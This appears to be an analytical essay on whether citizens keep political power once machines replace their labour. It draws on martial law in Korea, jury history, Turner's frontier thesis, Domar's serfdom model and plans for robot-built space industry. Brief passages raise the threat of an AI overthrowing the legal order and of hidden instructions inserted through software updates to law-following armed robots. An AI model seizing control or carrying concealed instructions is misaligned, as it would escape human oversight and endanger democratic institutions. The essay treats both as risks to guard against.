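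In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Citizens gathered outside, and 190 legislators got in and voted unanimously to end martial law. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out, which his troops didn't do. Four months later the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, and voters then elected his successor.

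None of these people succeeded by threatening to stop work, but they all depended on one another. If armed drones under Yoon's control had guarded the doors, the legislators couldn't have met. The court could still have ruled against him, but someone would have had to enforce the ruling.

### Voters

Politicians who lose an election usually leave office because officials, judges and soldiers obey the winners. Elections can therefore still protect citizens who have lost their economic leverage, as long as enough of these people stay loyal to the rules and the rulers can't replace them.

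The legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are fairly optimistic about this in *How to Count AIs*. They propose that AI agents act through "A-corps", companies that AIs run but identifiable people own. One objection is that such companies would gradually take control of the economy. The scholars reply that people could tax the companies and could still "vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". For example, voters could keep AI out of critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only if it had behaved well.

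This reply assumes that voting will still give citizens power, which is the point in doubt. But the proposal would solve a practical problem, because a government can't tax or punish an AI agent unless it can tell which agent did what and who owns it. Arbel and colleagues point out that states began to name and count individuals when they wanted to tax and conscript them. A register would let states do the same with AI agents, and it would be easier to create while voters still have leverage as workers.

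Elected politicians can evidently still forbid AI products. A European Union ban on AI apps that produce fake nude images of people began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. But the amendments that introduced the ban also postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Companies obey European law partly because they want European customers, and that reason would weaken if those customers lost their incomes.

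In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit organisations asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, Claims Journal reported. Ordinary people's organisations can therefore take the largest AI companies to court without anyone's permission. But filing a lawsuit is much easier than winning one, so the case is not yet evidence that they have power over AI policy.

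### Office-holders

People in office can keep their positions while losing control of decisions, if they rely on AI systems they don't understand or on donors they can't risk offending. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) describe a vicious circle in which inequality gives the rich more political influence, and a weakened democracy does less to reduce inequality. They think a sudden loss of jobs to AI could speed this up.

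Some of Bell and Korinek's remedies would work better than others under full automation. Stronger unions would lose most of their power once employers could do without workers. Public funding of election campaigns doesn't depend on anyone's labour, and limits on officials moving between government and the companies they regulate don't either. Bell and Korinek also recommend letting citizens decide directly how to spend part of the public budget.

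Choosing some office-holders by lot would make it harder still to buy influence, because they wouldn't have campaigns for donors to fund. In 2016 Ireland set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair. It recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in 2018. But parliament had created the assembly and was free to ignore its advice, so assemblies like this can improve a government's decisions only if the government is willing to listen.

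### Judges and jurors

Courts depend on other people to carry out their judgments, but juries can protect someone by refusing to act. In 1670, London jurors refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead of unlawful assembly. The court locked the jurors up without food and then fined them. One juror, Edward Bushel, challenged his imprisonment, and a higher court ruled that judges couldn't punish jurors for their verdict. The authorities needed Bushel's verdict because the law required it, even though nobody needed his labour.

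A government can get around juries by holding people without trial, as many have done. It then needs jailers or machines that will accept prisoners without a court order. A constitution can forbid such detention, but someone has to enforce the ban. Kuwait's constitution requires a new election within two months after the emir dissolves parliament. In 2024 the emir suspended both parliament and that article, and no institution had the power to stop him.

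Constitutional limits work better when many separate people would have to cooperate to break them. A single automated system that did the work of clerks, police and jailers would reduce that number. A prison could instead have a separate system that opens its doors whenever a court orders a release, and that the government couldn't alter without the court's consent. This would give judges some power to enforce their own orders, though someone would still have to inspect the system and protect it from the police.

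### Soldiers and police who can refuse

These protections ultimately depend on who controls the weapons. Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If one operator with the same 1% chance of refusing controls 1,000 armed robots, the chance that the order is carried out is 99%. Real soldiers influence one another, so their refusals aren't independent, and a single refusal may not stop the rest. But a few soldiers can start a mutiny, which can't happen when one operator controls all the robots.

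One solution is to require several people to approve any use of force inside the country. If five people from different institutions can each veto an illegal order, and each has a 20% chance of doing so, the order fails about 67% of the time ($1 - 0.8^5$). If the president chooses five loyalists who each have only a 1% chance of vetoing it, it fails about 5% of the time. So who appoints these people matters more than how many there are. The legislature and the courts would each need to appoint some of them, and the weapons would have to be built not to work without their approval.

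Another solution is to have the machines refuse illegal orders. Arbel and colleagues cite a proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and others to design AI agents that obey the law. A robot that reliably followed the law might protect democracy better than a frightened conscript. But someone has to decide what the law means when a president and a parliament disagree, and whoever can update the software can change which interpretation the robot follows. Independent experts would need to check the software and its updates for hidden instructions.

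A country could also keep enough human soldiers and police to resist a takeover. If machines fought better, keeping human soldiers would leave the country militarily weaker, and rival countries might exploit that. The argument for keeping people is stronger for police, who don't have to defeat a foreign army.

### Owners and rival elites

Spreading the ownership of machines would help people defend their political rights, because they could pay for lawyers, newspapers and campaigns without asking the government for money. It would also give more people a reason to resist confiscation. But a share is only a claim that a court has to enforce, and the government can freeze a brokerage account in minutes. People who jointly run a local power station or data centre would have somewhat more leverage, because they can refuse to supply what others may need. That leverage would come from property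 rather than labour, and they would have it only if the government couldn't easily seize the site or manage without it.

Rivalry among the powerful may be a more reliable protection, because it doesn't require them to care about anyone else. Elites who fear one another have reason to want independent courts and peaceful ways to settle who governs. Sometimes they also compete for popular support. In 1866 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives opposed a Liberal bill to extend the vote. The next year, partly to outdo the Liberals, they passed a broader one that roughly doubled the British electorate. Mass demonstrations by workers had also put pressure on Parliament.

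Arbel and colleagues hope for something similar among AIs. They expect many A-corps to profit from trade and therefore to defend the legal order against any AI that tried to overthrow it. That could prevent one system or company from taking over, which would be a major benefit. But companies can prosper under a legal order that gives ordinary people no vote. British Hong Kong had reliable courts and secure property for generations, yet London appointed its governor, and residents couldn't directly elect any legislators until 1991.

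Rival elites protect ordinary people only if they need them as allies, or if the rules elites make for themselves also cover everyone else. Disraeli could benefit from new voters because votes already decided who governed Britain. If companies or generals could settle their disputes with machines alone, they would have little reason to seek public support.

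## Why open frontiers were linked to liberty

People who can't change their government may still be able to leave it. For most of the nineteenth century, a white American who disliked an employer, a landlord or a state legislature could move west and start a farm. In an 1893 essay, the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that this possibility had made the United States democratic. The essay opens his collection *The Frontier in American History* (Turner, 1920), in which he kept returning to the idea.

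### Turner's thesis

The US census office mapped the frontier as a line beyond which fewer than two people lived per square mile. In 1890 it reported that it could no longer draw the line because settlers had reached so many scattered parts of the West. Turner saw this as the end of an era. He thought historians had paid too much attention to what colonists brought from Europe and too little to the land they moved to. On each new frontier, he argued, settlers had to start again with a log cabin and a few tools, and the society they built was a little less European than the one before.

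Turner argued that the frontier's most important effect had been to promote democracy, in Europe as well as in America. While land was free, he wrote, people could make an independent living, and "economic power secures political power". But he also blamed frontier individualism for reckless banks and for politicians who gave government jobs to their supporters.

### How free land could make people freer

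The thesis combines several mechanisms, and they don't all need the same things to work.

Free land gives workers an outside option, the best they can get by refusing or leaving an arrangement. Suppose a family can earn 10 a year by farming free land. A mill owner in Massachusetts who offers 7 will lose workers until he raises the offer close to 10. Most of them never have to move, as long as the owner believes they might. But leaving is expensive. If the journey, the tools and the months before the first harvest cost the equivalent of 3 a year, the farm is worth only 7 to them, and the owner only has to pay 7. Turner called free land a "gate of escape", and the cost of using it affects the wages of everyone who stays.

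People can also bargain with governments when they are scarce. A new state with few inhabitants wants more people to clear land, pay taxes and fight. Turner pointed out that the western states of the early nineteenth century joined the union with a wide franchise, and that older states then had to extend theirs because their own people were leaving. He cited New York in 1821 and Virginia in 1830, where the western counties forced the state to widen the franchise. People who move away withhold their work and taxes permanently, not just for a few weeks as strikers withhold their work.

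Distance also protects people by making them expensive to govern. In 1763 the British king forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians, but they went anyway. Edmund Burke later warned Parliament that refusing to grant people land wouldn't stop them from occupying it. "You can not station garrisons in every part of these deserts," he said. Turner wrote that frontier settlers came to see the tax collector as an oppressor, and it is much easier to act on that view when the collector lives far away.

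Finally, people on the frontier may get used to doing without authority because they build their own houses and settle their own disputes. They may pass this habit on to children who grow up long after the frontier has moved on.

### Free land can also produce serfs

In the early sixteenth century, Russian peasants could still leave their landlords, and land was plentiful. By the middle of the seventeenth, they were serfs, legally bound to a lord and forced to work for him. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar argued that plentiful land was one of the reasons. He credited the idea to earlier writers, especially the Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer, but gave it a simple economic form.

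If land is unlimited and equally good everywhere, and farming takes only land and work, landlords can't profit by hiring families. A family that can earn 10 on free land has to be paid about 10, which is all it produces for the landlord. Giving landlords legal ownership of all the land changes little, because they still bid against each other for families. They can profit only once the government forbids families to leave. If a family needs 5 to survive, its landlord can then take the other 5.

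Landlords can also live on rent from free tenants once land runs out. Suppose the population grows until each family produces 8 units of food on average, but one more family would add only 5 to the harvest because the fields are crowded. Landlords can then leave each family 5 units and keep 3 as rent without forcing anyone.

| Situation | A family produces | It keeps | The landlord gets |
|---|---|---|---|
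| Plentiful land, families may leave | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Plentiful land, families may not leave | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Crowded land, families may leave | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Domar concluded that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, but few great landlords. In the South, planters had plentiful land and lived off it by using slaves. In practice, some land is better than the rest and farming takes some money, so Domar expected a few estates with hired workers even where land was plentiful.

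Russia's government was almost constantly at war and couldn't pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them estates and expected peasants to support them. From 1552 it conquered the Volga valley, where the soil was better, and peasants left the centre of the country to farm there. The richest lords lured away many of those who remained. The state relied on the poorer landowners for military service, and eventually it gave them the ban on peasants moving that they wanted. The new frontier therefore helped make the peasants less free. In the early nineteenth century, Russian novelists still described a landowner's wealth by the number of "souls", or male serfs, he owned, and seldom mentioned his acres.

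In the example, the family gets either 10 or 5 from the same scarcity of labour, depending on whether the landlord can get the law changed. Domar admitted that his model couldn't predict which would happen, because it treats the government's choice as given. England was his hardest case, because serfdom went on declining there even after the Black Death of 1348 killed so many people that land became plentiful. Domar suggested that English landowners were too divided to restore serfdom, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted other peasants to be free to come to them.

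### Scarce labour in Bohemia and Estonia

England and Russia differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of scarce labour. Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, therefore compared villages within one country. They used a 1757 tax register covering 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. The average village had 13 or 14 households and owed its lord 27 days of work a week.

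Scarce labour made each serf's work in these villages more valuable to the lord, who then had more reason to demand it. But it could also raise what serfs might earn elsewhere, such as in a town, making them harder to exploit. Klein and Ogilvie found that the first effect was stronger. In about three quarters of the villages, 10% more land per household went with 2% to 3.4% more days of forced work. When they included the work of the serfs' animals, the increase was 5% to 10% in most villages. The effect faded where labour was extremely scarce, probably because families needed nearly all their time to feed themselves.

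Nearby towns did almost nothing to reduce forced work, because serfs needed their lord's permission to move and the crown forbade lords to compete for them by demanding less work.

Part of this pattern may simply reflect rent, since a family with a bigger farm may have owed more work for the extra land. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, avoids this problem by measuring how many days of work Estonian serfs owed per unit of land, about 6 hectares. Three plagues also gave Raster something close to a natural experiment by making labour suddenly scarce on some manors but not on others. The last, in 1710–12, killed more than half of Estonia's people, with deaths ranging from none on some manors to every serf on others. Within a county, Raster found that none of a manor's earlier characteristics, such as its soil or distance from a road, predicted how many would die.

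After that plague, landlords demanded an average of 27.5 days of work a week for each unit of land. Most households had half a unit or less, so they owed up to about 14 days a week, shared among several people. On manors whose population had fallen by one standard deviation more than average, landlords demanded about two extra days per unit. The estimate rises to about five when Raster uses only the losses that recorded plague deaths can explain, with a margin of error from almost zero to about ten. The two earlier plagues had much smaller effects, of 2% to 3%. The evidence supports Domar on the direction of the effect, but its size is quite uncertain.

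Estonian serfs had almost nowhere to go because their German-speaking lords, though only a few per cent of the population, controlled the towns, judged cases in the local courts and helped one another recover runaways. After serfdom ended in 1816–19, Estonians could legally move, though landlords could still charge rent in days of work. Much as Turner would have expected, those who moved went to manors that demanded, on average, 2.3 fewer days of work per unit of land than the ones they left.

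### Frontiers across the Americas

By the broadest count in *The Myth of the Frontier* (García-Jimeno and Robinson, 2011), every independent country in the Americas except Haiti and El Salvador had some frontier land in the mid-nineteenth century. By the paper's preferred measure, the frontier covered 72.5% of the United States, 74.8% of Brazil and all of Uruguay. If free land were enough to make a country democratic, Latin America should have had some of the world's oldest stable democracies.

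García-Jimeno and Robinson think the difference depended on who got the land. In 1862 the Homestead Act offered American settlers 160 acres if they lived on the land and farmed it for five years. Costa Rica and Colombia passed and enforced somewhat similar laws. In Argentina, Chile and Guatemala, powerful families gave much of the frontier to themselves and their associates. Some settlers in Argentina opened up new land and then struggled to keep it, because officials broke their promises or local elites pushed them aside.

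To test this in 21 countries, García-Jimeno and Robinson combined each country's share of frontier land in 1850 with a score from 1 to 7 for how strictly its institutions limited the head of government. Nine countries scored 1, meaning their rulers had almost unlimited power. Costa Rica and Colombia scored 3, and the United States and Canada scored 7. The table shows what the study's main estimates imply for a country with 10 percentage points more frontier land. Its democracy scale runs from −10 to 10.

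| Limits on the ruler in 1850 | Income per person in 2007 | Average democracy score, 1900–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | about \$200 lower | 0.5 points higher |
| 3 | about \$2,200 higher | 0.8 points higher |
| 7 (strictest) | about \$6,900 higher | 1.3 points higher |

The income results fit García-Jimeno and Robinson's theory well. Where limits on the ruler were weak, a large frontier brought no prosperity and may have done slight harm. The democracy results support Turner more than the study's title suggests. A larger frontier went with more democracy at every level of the institutional score, and in the years after 1950, the frontier's effect no longer clearly depended on the institutions of 1850.

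These estimates are fragile, and García-Jimeno and Robinson call them tentative. Only the United States and Canada scored above 5, so the figures for strict limits depend heavily on two countries that may have become rich and democratic for other reasons. The study also counts Chile's Atacama Desert and the plains of Oklahoma equally as frontier, though the desert would hardly have given a farmer an outside option.

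### The habits that frontier life left behind

Americans in places that spent longer on the frontier still differ from other Americans. *Frontier Culture* (Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse, 2017) counts how many years each US county spent on the frontier between 1790 and 1890. It defines a county as frontier while it was within 100 km of the census frontier line and had fewer than six people per square mile. The average was 18 years and the longest was 63. Cass County and Johnson County in Illinois have equally low population densities today, but Cass was on the frontier for 10 years and Johnson for 32.

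Nobody surveyed nineteenth-century settlers about their values, so Bazzi and colleagues used children's names to measure individualism. Psychologists have found that parents in individualistic cultures are more likely to choose uncommon names, perhaps because they want their children to stand out. Children on the frontier were about 2 percentage points more likely than children elsewhere to have a name outside their region's ten most popular. The difference is small, and even a name like Luke could count as uncommon. Still, a similar difference appeared in the 1940 census, half a century after the frontier closed.

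Bazzi and colleagues find that people in counties that spent longer on the frontier are more opposed to redistribution and government regulation, and that property taxes there are lower. Each extra decade on the frontier goes with 3.5% more votes for Republican candidates in presidential elections since 2000. These differences remain when they compare counties within the same state and control for climate, soil and population density.

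People who already valued independence may have been more likely to go west. Bazzi and colleagues followed families from the 1870 census to the 1880 census and found that this explained part of the frontier's greater individualism. To isolate the effect of living on the frontier, they used changes in immigration levels, which affected how quickly a frontier county filled up but had little to do with the character of its first settlers. They concluded that the frontier both attracted individualists and made people more individualistic.

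That supports Turner's claim about character, and some later work supports his claim about what he called the "freedom to rise". *Individualistic culture increases economic mobility in the United States* uses the same county data and links a county's longer frontier experience to better earnings for people who grew up there. But people can dislike government without being free of it, and neither study tests whether the frontier created democracy. If most people come to depend on public payments, a culture that opposes redistribution could leave them with less security and less independence.

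### Free for whom

Turner called the frontier land free, though he knew that Native Americans lived on it and wrote that each frontier "was won by a series of Indian wars". In 1832 Georgia gave the Cherokees' land to white citizens by lottery while the Cherokees were still living on it. Six years later, soldiers forced about 16,000 of them to move west, and thousands died. An economic historian who admires the research on frontier culture nevertheless writes, in Broadstreet's *On the Frontier Thesis*, that Turner's thesis at best "glossed over genocide". Bazzi and colleagues also acknowledge that settlers and soldiers took the land by violence.

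This objection applies to Turner's argument as well as his wording. Settlers gained their outside option by taking it from Native Americans. The objection also weakens the claim that distance from government made settlers free, because they relied on the federal army to take the land and on federal land offices to confirm their ownership.

Slavery moved west with settlement. Between 1790 and 1860, slaveholders and traders forced about a million people to move from the older slave states to new cotton land farther south and west. Turner treated slavery as an "incident" in the larger story of expansion, though he admitted that the spread of cotton plantations had destroyed the early democratic tendencies of the Gulf Coast states. Domar's theory explains the spread of slavery much better. Fertile land was plentiful, planters wanted to live from it without working, and the law let them own the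 people who did the work. Domar was less sure why northerners hadn't also used slaves in large numbers, but suspected that the climate played a part.

Free Black Americans gained little from the political changes that Turner admired. The 1821 New York convention he cited made it much easier for white men to vote, but required Black men to own property worth \$250 to do so. Bazzi and colleagues found no link between a county's time on the frontier and the political views of its Black residents today, which makes sense if their ancestors had little chance to claim land and prosper there.

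The frontier did benefit some women. Wyoming Territory, where men greatly outnumbered women, gave women the vote in 1869, half a century before the whole country did. Some of its legislators hoped this would attract more settlers, which fits Turner's idea that people have more bargaining power when they are scarce.

Even white men often couldn't afford to go west. The historian Clarence Danhof estimated that setting up a western farm in the 1850s took about \$1,000. A labourer who earned a dollar a day for 300 days a year and saved a third of it would have needed ten years to save that much. Turner himself saw that settling was becoming more expensive. A family could clear a farm in the Ohio valley with very little money, but the dry lands of the far West needed irrigation and the mines needed machinery, so large companies took the lead there. He wondered whether so much economic power in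 so few hands might leave democracy "an appearance rather than a reality".

Workers could benefit from the frontier without going there, so the cost of farming is a weaker objection than it looks. If a farmer's son in New Hampshire went to Illinois instead of to a cotton mill, the mill had one fewer applicant and its other workers could ask for higher wages. Immigrants reduced this effect, because they often arrived in eastern cities unable to afford a farm, and mill owners could hire them instead. How much the frontier raised eastern wages depended on how fast workers left compared with how fast new ones arrived.

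### Leaving without being needed

Turner was right that free land could make people freer, but only if they could afford to reach it, had a legal right to leave, and could keep what they claimed. In the United States, those who met these conditions were mostly white families with some savings. Workers who stayed in the East probably gained something too, and white men may have got the vote sooner as a result. Serfs in Bohemia and Estonia gained nothing from plentiful land while their lords could stop them from leaving.

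Only some of these gains depended on other people needing the settlers. A family that eats what it grows can live on its own land even if no employer or government needs them. But the mill owner raised wages only to keep workers, and older states widened the vote partly because they were losing people. If a machine could do the family's work for 2, the owner would let them leave rather than pay them 10, or even 7.

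Distance can protect people whom nobody needs, but only while they remain hard to reach. Russian serfs who fled to the Cossacks on the River Don were fairly safe in the seventeenth century because the Cossacks refused to send them back. In 1707 Peter the Great sent soldiers to recover the runaways, and when the Cossacks rebelled, his army crushed them.

Domar's theory also implies that valuable labour can put workers' freedom at risk, since it gave landlords a reason to enserf them. He argued that as population grows and wages fall towards subsistence, a free worker costs hardly more than a slave, so owning people becomes pointless and they "become free provided they stay poor". Machines that did the work more cheaply could have the same effect, since a landlord who doesn't need people's labour has no reason to stop them from leaving.

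But people whose labour is worthless to others may still have something that others want. Settlers in the United States had little use for the labour of most Native Americans, but they wanted the land, so they drove its owners off it. Spanish colonisers, by contrast, forced Andean villagers to work in the silver mines at Potosí because they needed miners.

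## Whether a frontier worked by machines can still offer liberty

Nobody lives on the Moon, Mars or the asteroids, so settlers could go there without displacing anyone. But they would need machines even to breathe, and the machines would probably arrive before them.

### How robots would open a frontier

Four NASA scientists and engineers have worked out how machines could build an industry in space before many people move there. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose first landing about 8 tonnes of equipment on the Moon, including excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots to assemble the parts. These machines would use lunar soil to make a second set, which would be cruder and 2.5 times as heavy because early lunar metal would be weak. Later sets would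 improve until the lunar industry needed nothing from Earth.

| Generation | Who runs the robots | What Earth still sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People on Earth or at a small outpost | Complete machines |
| 2 | People on Earth | Robots and nearly all electronics |
| 3 | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy | 10% of electronics |
| 4 | Mostly the robots, under close supervision | 5% of electronics |
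| 5 | The robots, under loose supervision | 1% of electronics |
| 6 | The robots, almost alone | Nothing |

In the slower version of the plan, 12 tonnes of equipment from Earth grow into 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. In the fastest version, 41 tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. Spacecraft would then take 72 tonnes of machinery to the asteroid belt, which has far more material. If the industry tripled its energy use every year, it would overtake the United States in 11 years.

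These numbers are very uncertain. If energy use grew by 20% a year instead of tripling, overtaking the United States would take 63 years. The 3D printers on sale at the time were so slow that each generation might have needed ten years rather than two. Metzger and colleagues put the cost of launching 12 tonnes at about \$0.5 billion, but that leaves out developing the robots and paying people to operate them. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) gives a more complete estimate, in which developing the hardware and running a lunar outpost would take less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station.

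The first workers on this frontier would mostly live on Earth. Like the controllers in Perth who look after driverless trucks, they would operate machines they might never see. They would see the result of a command sent to the Moon after about 2.5 seconds, a manageable delay. But remote control wouldn't work in the asteroid belt, and the total wage bill for operators would grow with the number of robots, so Metzger and colleagues want the robots to become autonomous. They consider a human outpost on the Moon highly desirable in the early years, but not essential.

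They also warn that the first country to control such an industry would have a "perpetual lead" over the others. If two countries' industries both tripled every year and one started two years earlier, the older industry would stay nine times as large as the other until it began to run out of room. Later settlers might find that somebody already owned most of the machinery in the solar system.

In an essay for Society & Space, Andy Lockhart, Aidan While and Simon Marvin describe three ways in which robots open up places that people can't easily reach. Robots can survive there for long periods, they can map what is there, and they can drill, process and build. Governments and companies have often used maps to claim disputed frontiers, and robots let them draw the maps and exploit the land from a distance. If they are right, robots could remove one reason frontiers attracted people who wanted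 to escape authority, because owners and governments would have some control over the place before any settler arrived.

### Lunar and asteroid mining in 2026

No company has yet mined the Moon or an asteroid commercially. *Moon Mining* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that nobody has demonstrated any of the necessary technology in a working lunar mine. Prototype tests have had mixed results. In March 2025 NASA tested a drill on the Moon, but the spacecraft carrying it fell on its side in a crater, which cut the test short. A shield that repels moon dust worked. A mine would also need power, water and roads, and its machines would have to survive temperatures from −418 to 302 degrees Fahrenheit (−250 to 150°C) and nights that last two weeks.

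Some customers are willing to commit money anyway. GAO mentions a company that reported almost \$500 million in purchase agreements and government contracts for helium-3, a rare gas used to cool quantum computers. The technology for collecting it is at an early stage. In August the Seattle company Interlune (2026) announced that it had extracted ordinary helium that it had put into simulated moon dirt on Earth. The next month it raised \$5 million for lunar infrastructure (Boyle, 2026, *Interlune raises $5M for initiatives that go beyond mining the moon*).

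Asteroid mining is no further along. Two early companies, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, had failed by 2019. AstroForge, a newer one, lost contact with its first asteroid probe soon after launch in 2025. The company's website gives both late 2026 and 2027 as the launch date for the next probe. AstroForge also plans a 2027 mission that would receive no commands from the ground after separating from its rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*).

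The most ambitious plans come from Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX. In August, after SpaceX reported a \$542 million quarterly loss from its launch business, Musk told investors that the company would build satellite factories on the Moon, according to Kovac in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. SpaceX's Starship rocket would deliver robots to help make the satellites, according to Loupia (2026) in *Et maintenant, SpaceX veut construire des usines sur la Lune*. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* that SpaceX is also competing for \$10 billion in NASA contracts to build a lunar base.

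Ten years earlier, Musk had offered a different reason to leave Earth, which was that Mars would have plenty of jobs. Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying that "Mars would have a labor shortage for a long time."

### Many small worlds

The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill thought people should live in space rather than on other planets. In the 1970s he designed large rotating habitats that would run on sunlight and grow their own food. A habitat of about 10,000 people would have enough specialists to import little except raw materials, according to Reason's review of his 1977 book *The High Frontier*. Residents could choose their own landscape and climate.

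Residents of space habitats could also leave. Away from a planet's gravity, travel takes little energy, so moving between habitats would be cheap, if slow. The reviewer concluded that despotism need not be worse in space than on Earth. Here the frontier protects people by giving them somewhere else to go, because the cheaper it is to leave, the better a government has to treat the residents it wants to keep.

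Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who founded the Mars Society, prefers Mars because it is far from any existing government. In *The Significance of the Martian Frontier*, Zubrin (1994) writes that even in Antarctica "the cops are too close". He argues that medieval Europe had plenty of forests and empty land, but somebody already owned it all, so people without a place in society couldn't make one. In his view, America gave them somewhere to go, and Mars could do the same.

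Zubrin argues that labour would be scarcer on Mars than anything else, so employers would pay workers more and treat them better than on Earth. He expects people on Earth would see this and demand the same. Zubrin (1995) lists higher pay among the reasons people would move, along with escape from tradition and oppression.

### If robots supply the labour

Zubrin's wage argument depends on a labor shortage. Metzger and colleagues point out that neither he nor O'Neill considered robot workers, probably because robots were then too primitive. If a robot can build a greenhouse on Mars, a settler earns no more for that work than the robot costs. The settler also needs air, food and a heated room, while the robot needs only power and spare parts.

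Zubrin says the labour shortage in nineteenth-century America forced people to invent labour-saving machines. The same pressure would be far stronger on Mars, where keeping a worker alive costs so much, and many of the machines would exist before the first settler arrived. He also complains that modern America treats each additional citizen as a burden because it is no longer short of workers. By that reasoning, a Martian society full of robots would treat new settlers as a burden too.

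He still makes this argument in his 2024 book *The New World on Mars*. In the book, labour is still scarce and settlers pay for imports mainly by selling inventions to Earth, according to space writer Rand Simberg's review in The New Atlantis, *There Is a Planet B*. Settlers could make a living this way if people remained the best inventors. Under full automation, machines could invent too, and there would be little reason to send them to Mars to do it.

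People might still be scarce as companions or as parents of the next generation. A settlement with no work for newcomers could welcome them because its residents wanted friends and partners. But scarcity could also be dangerous, especially for women. The landlords Domar described enserfed peasants because they were valuable, and a settlement that wanted to grow might similarly pressure women to have children.

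Machines do less to weaken Zubrin's argument about distance. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and ships can make the journey efficiently only about every 26 months, so a government on Earth would struggle to police people there directly. But distance would not protect settlers from robots already on Mars that someone else controlled.

Automation may also leave fewer people wanting to go. The Space Review's *Space as frontier* asks what would be left for "asteroid homesteaders" if machines ran the mines. The same machines could make people on Earth rich enough to want to stay. People in a poor world might want to emigrate but be unable to pay, while a world that could afford space colonies might have few volunteers. This argument overlooks people who are comfortable but have no say in how they are governed. Some of them might go for liberty if they had the money.

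Alex Tolley, who lectures in biology and writes about spaceflight, expects people to settle the solar system far more slowly than robots industrialise it. Tolley reads the plan as meaning that robots could do their work in decades, but thinks it could take centuries for enough people to move or be born there to fill the cities the robots had built.

### Borrowing from Turner

Many of these hopes rest on Turner's claim that the frontier made America democratic. Bunk's *Space Isn’t the Final Frontier* finds the same idea in O'Neill's book and in the philosophy of the National Space Society, an American organisation that promotes space settlement. It also points out that most historians have abandoned the idea. The historian William Cronon wrote in 1987 that Turner's critics had "left little of his argument intact", though he tried to explain why Turner's influence had lasted.

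Space is an even harder place for a poor family to start again than the American West was. According to an article in The Space Review, railways, speculators, and logging and mining companies did most of the settling in the West, and two thirds of homesteaders had failed by 1890. The article predicts that companies will dominate space even more. According to another article in the same publication, Britain had to send supplies and soldiers to save its first Australian colonists, and later paid for free settlers' passage.

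Zubrin estimates that moving to Mars could cost about \$300,000, and Simberg thinks many homeowners could easily afford that. The poorer half of Americans could not, since they have at most \$33,000 in wealth per adult, and they would struggle to save the rest if automation had lowered their wages.

This criticism is strong against the idea that frontiers by themselves make people free. It weakens O'Neill's case less, because being able to leave a bad government is valuable whether or not Turner was right about America. Zubrin also has a fair answer to people who compare settling Mars with imperialism, which is that imperialism was evil because of what it did to the people already living in the lands it took over, and nobody lives on Mars.

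### Air, water and weapons

Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, fears that space settlements would favour tyrants. A dictator on Earth can't easily cut off people's air, but in a settlement, whoever controls the equipment that makes oxygen and cleans water can threaten everyone who depends on it. Residents can't flee into the wilderness. Cockell, who edited *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth* (2015), also expects rulers to justify surveillance on safety grounds, because one saboteur could kill everybody.

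Autonomous machines make part of this worse. Technicians who run an air plant can refuse an order to cut off a neighbourhood, especially if their own families live there. If the plant is automated, a ruler who has the password can cut off the air without anyone's help.

Machines could also make oxygen so easy to produce that no one could monopolise it. Cockell wants settlements to have many separate oxygen producers to prevent such a monopoly. One of the chemical plants in Metzger and colleagues' plan weighs about 760 kg and makes 1.8 kg of gases and liquids an hour. A person needs roughly 0.84 kg of oxygen a day, so a plant that made only oxygen and ran 70% of the time could supply 36 people. A settlement of a few hundred people could have a dozen such plants with different owners. That would help only if the owners also had their own power, spare parts and access to ice, because a ruler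 who controlled the electricity could shut down every plant at once.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, worries that space colonisation would endanger Earth as well as the settlers. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that people who can move asteroids could also aim them at a planet. He expects settlements in the harsh environment of space to have strict, hierarchical governments, and independent worlds to distrust and eventually fight one another. He would rather people gave up large-scale colonisation for the foreseeable future.

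For Deudney, the distance that Zubrin values is part of the danger, because Earth's inspectors could not reach a remote settlement any more than its police could. Governments on Earth would have a strong reason to control any settlement that could move asteroids, even if it had never threatened them. A settlement might therefore be freer if governments could see that it lacked that ability. Deudney's forecast depends on a long series of events that may never happen, and distant settlements might ignore one another. But a self-expanding robot industry would bring the necessary technology much sooner, possibly before many people lived in space.

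### Who may own what

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, as published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". It gives every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies, and forbids states to appropriate any of them by claiming sovereignty, by occupation or by other means. Lockhart, While and Marvin write that the treaty protected space resources as the "common heritage" of mankind, but the treaty doesn't use that phrase.

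The phrase "common heritage of mankind" comes from the Moon Agreement of 1979, which also calls for an international system to govern mining once it becomes feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong to the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China aren't among them. A common heritage suggests that everyone should share the proceeds of mining, while the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires only that countries use space for the benefit of all, without specifying how.

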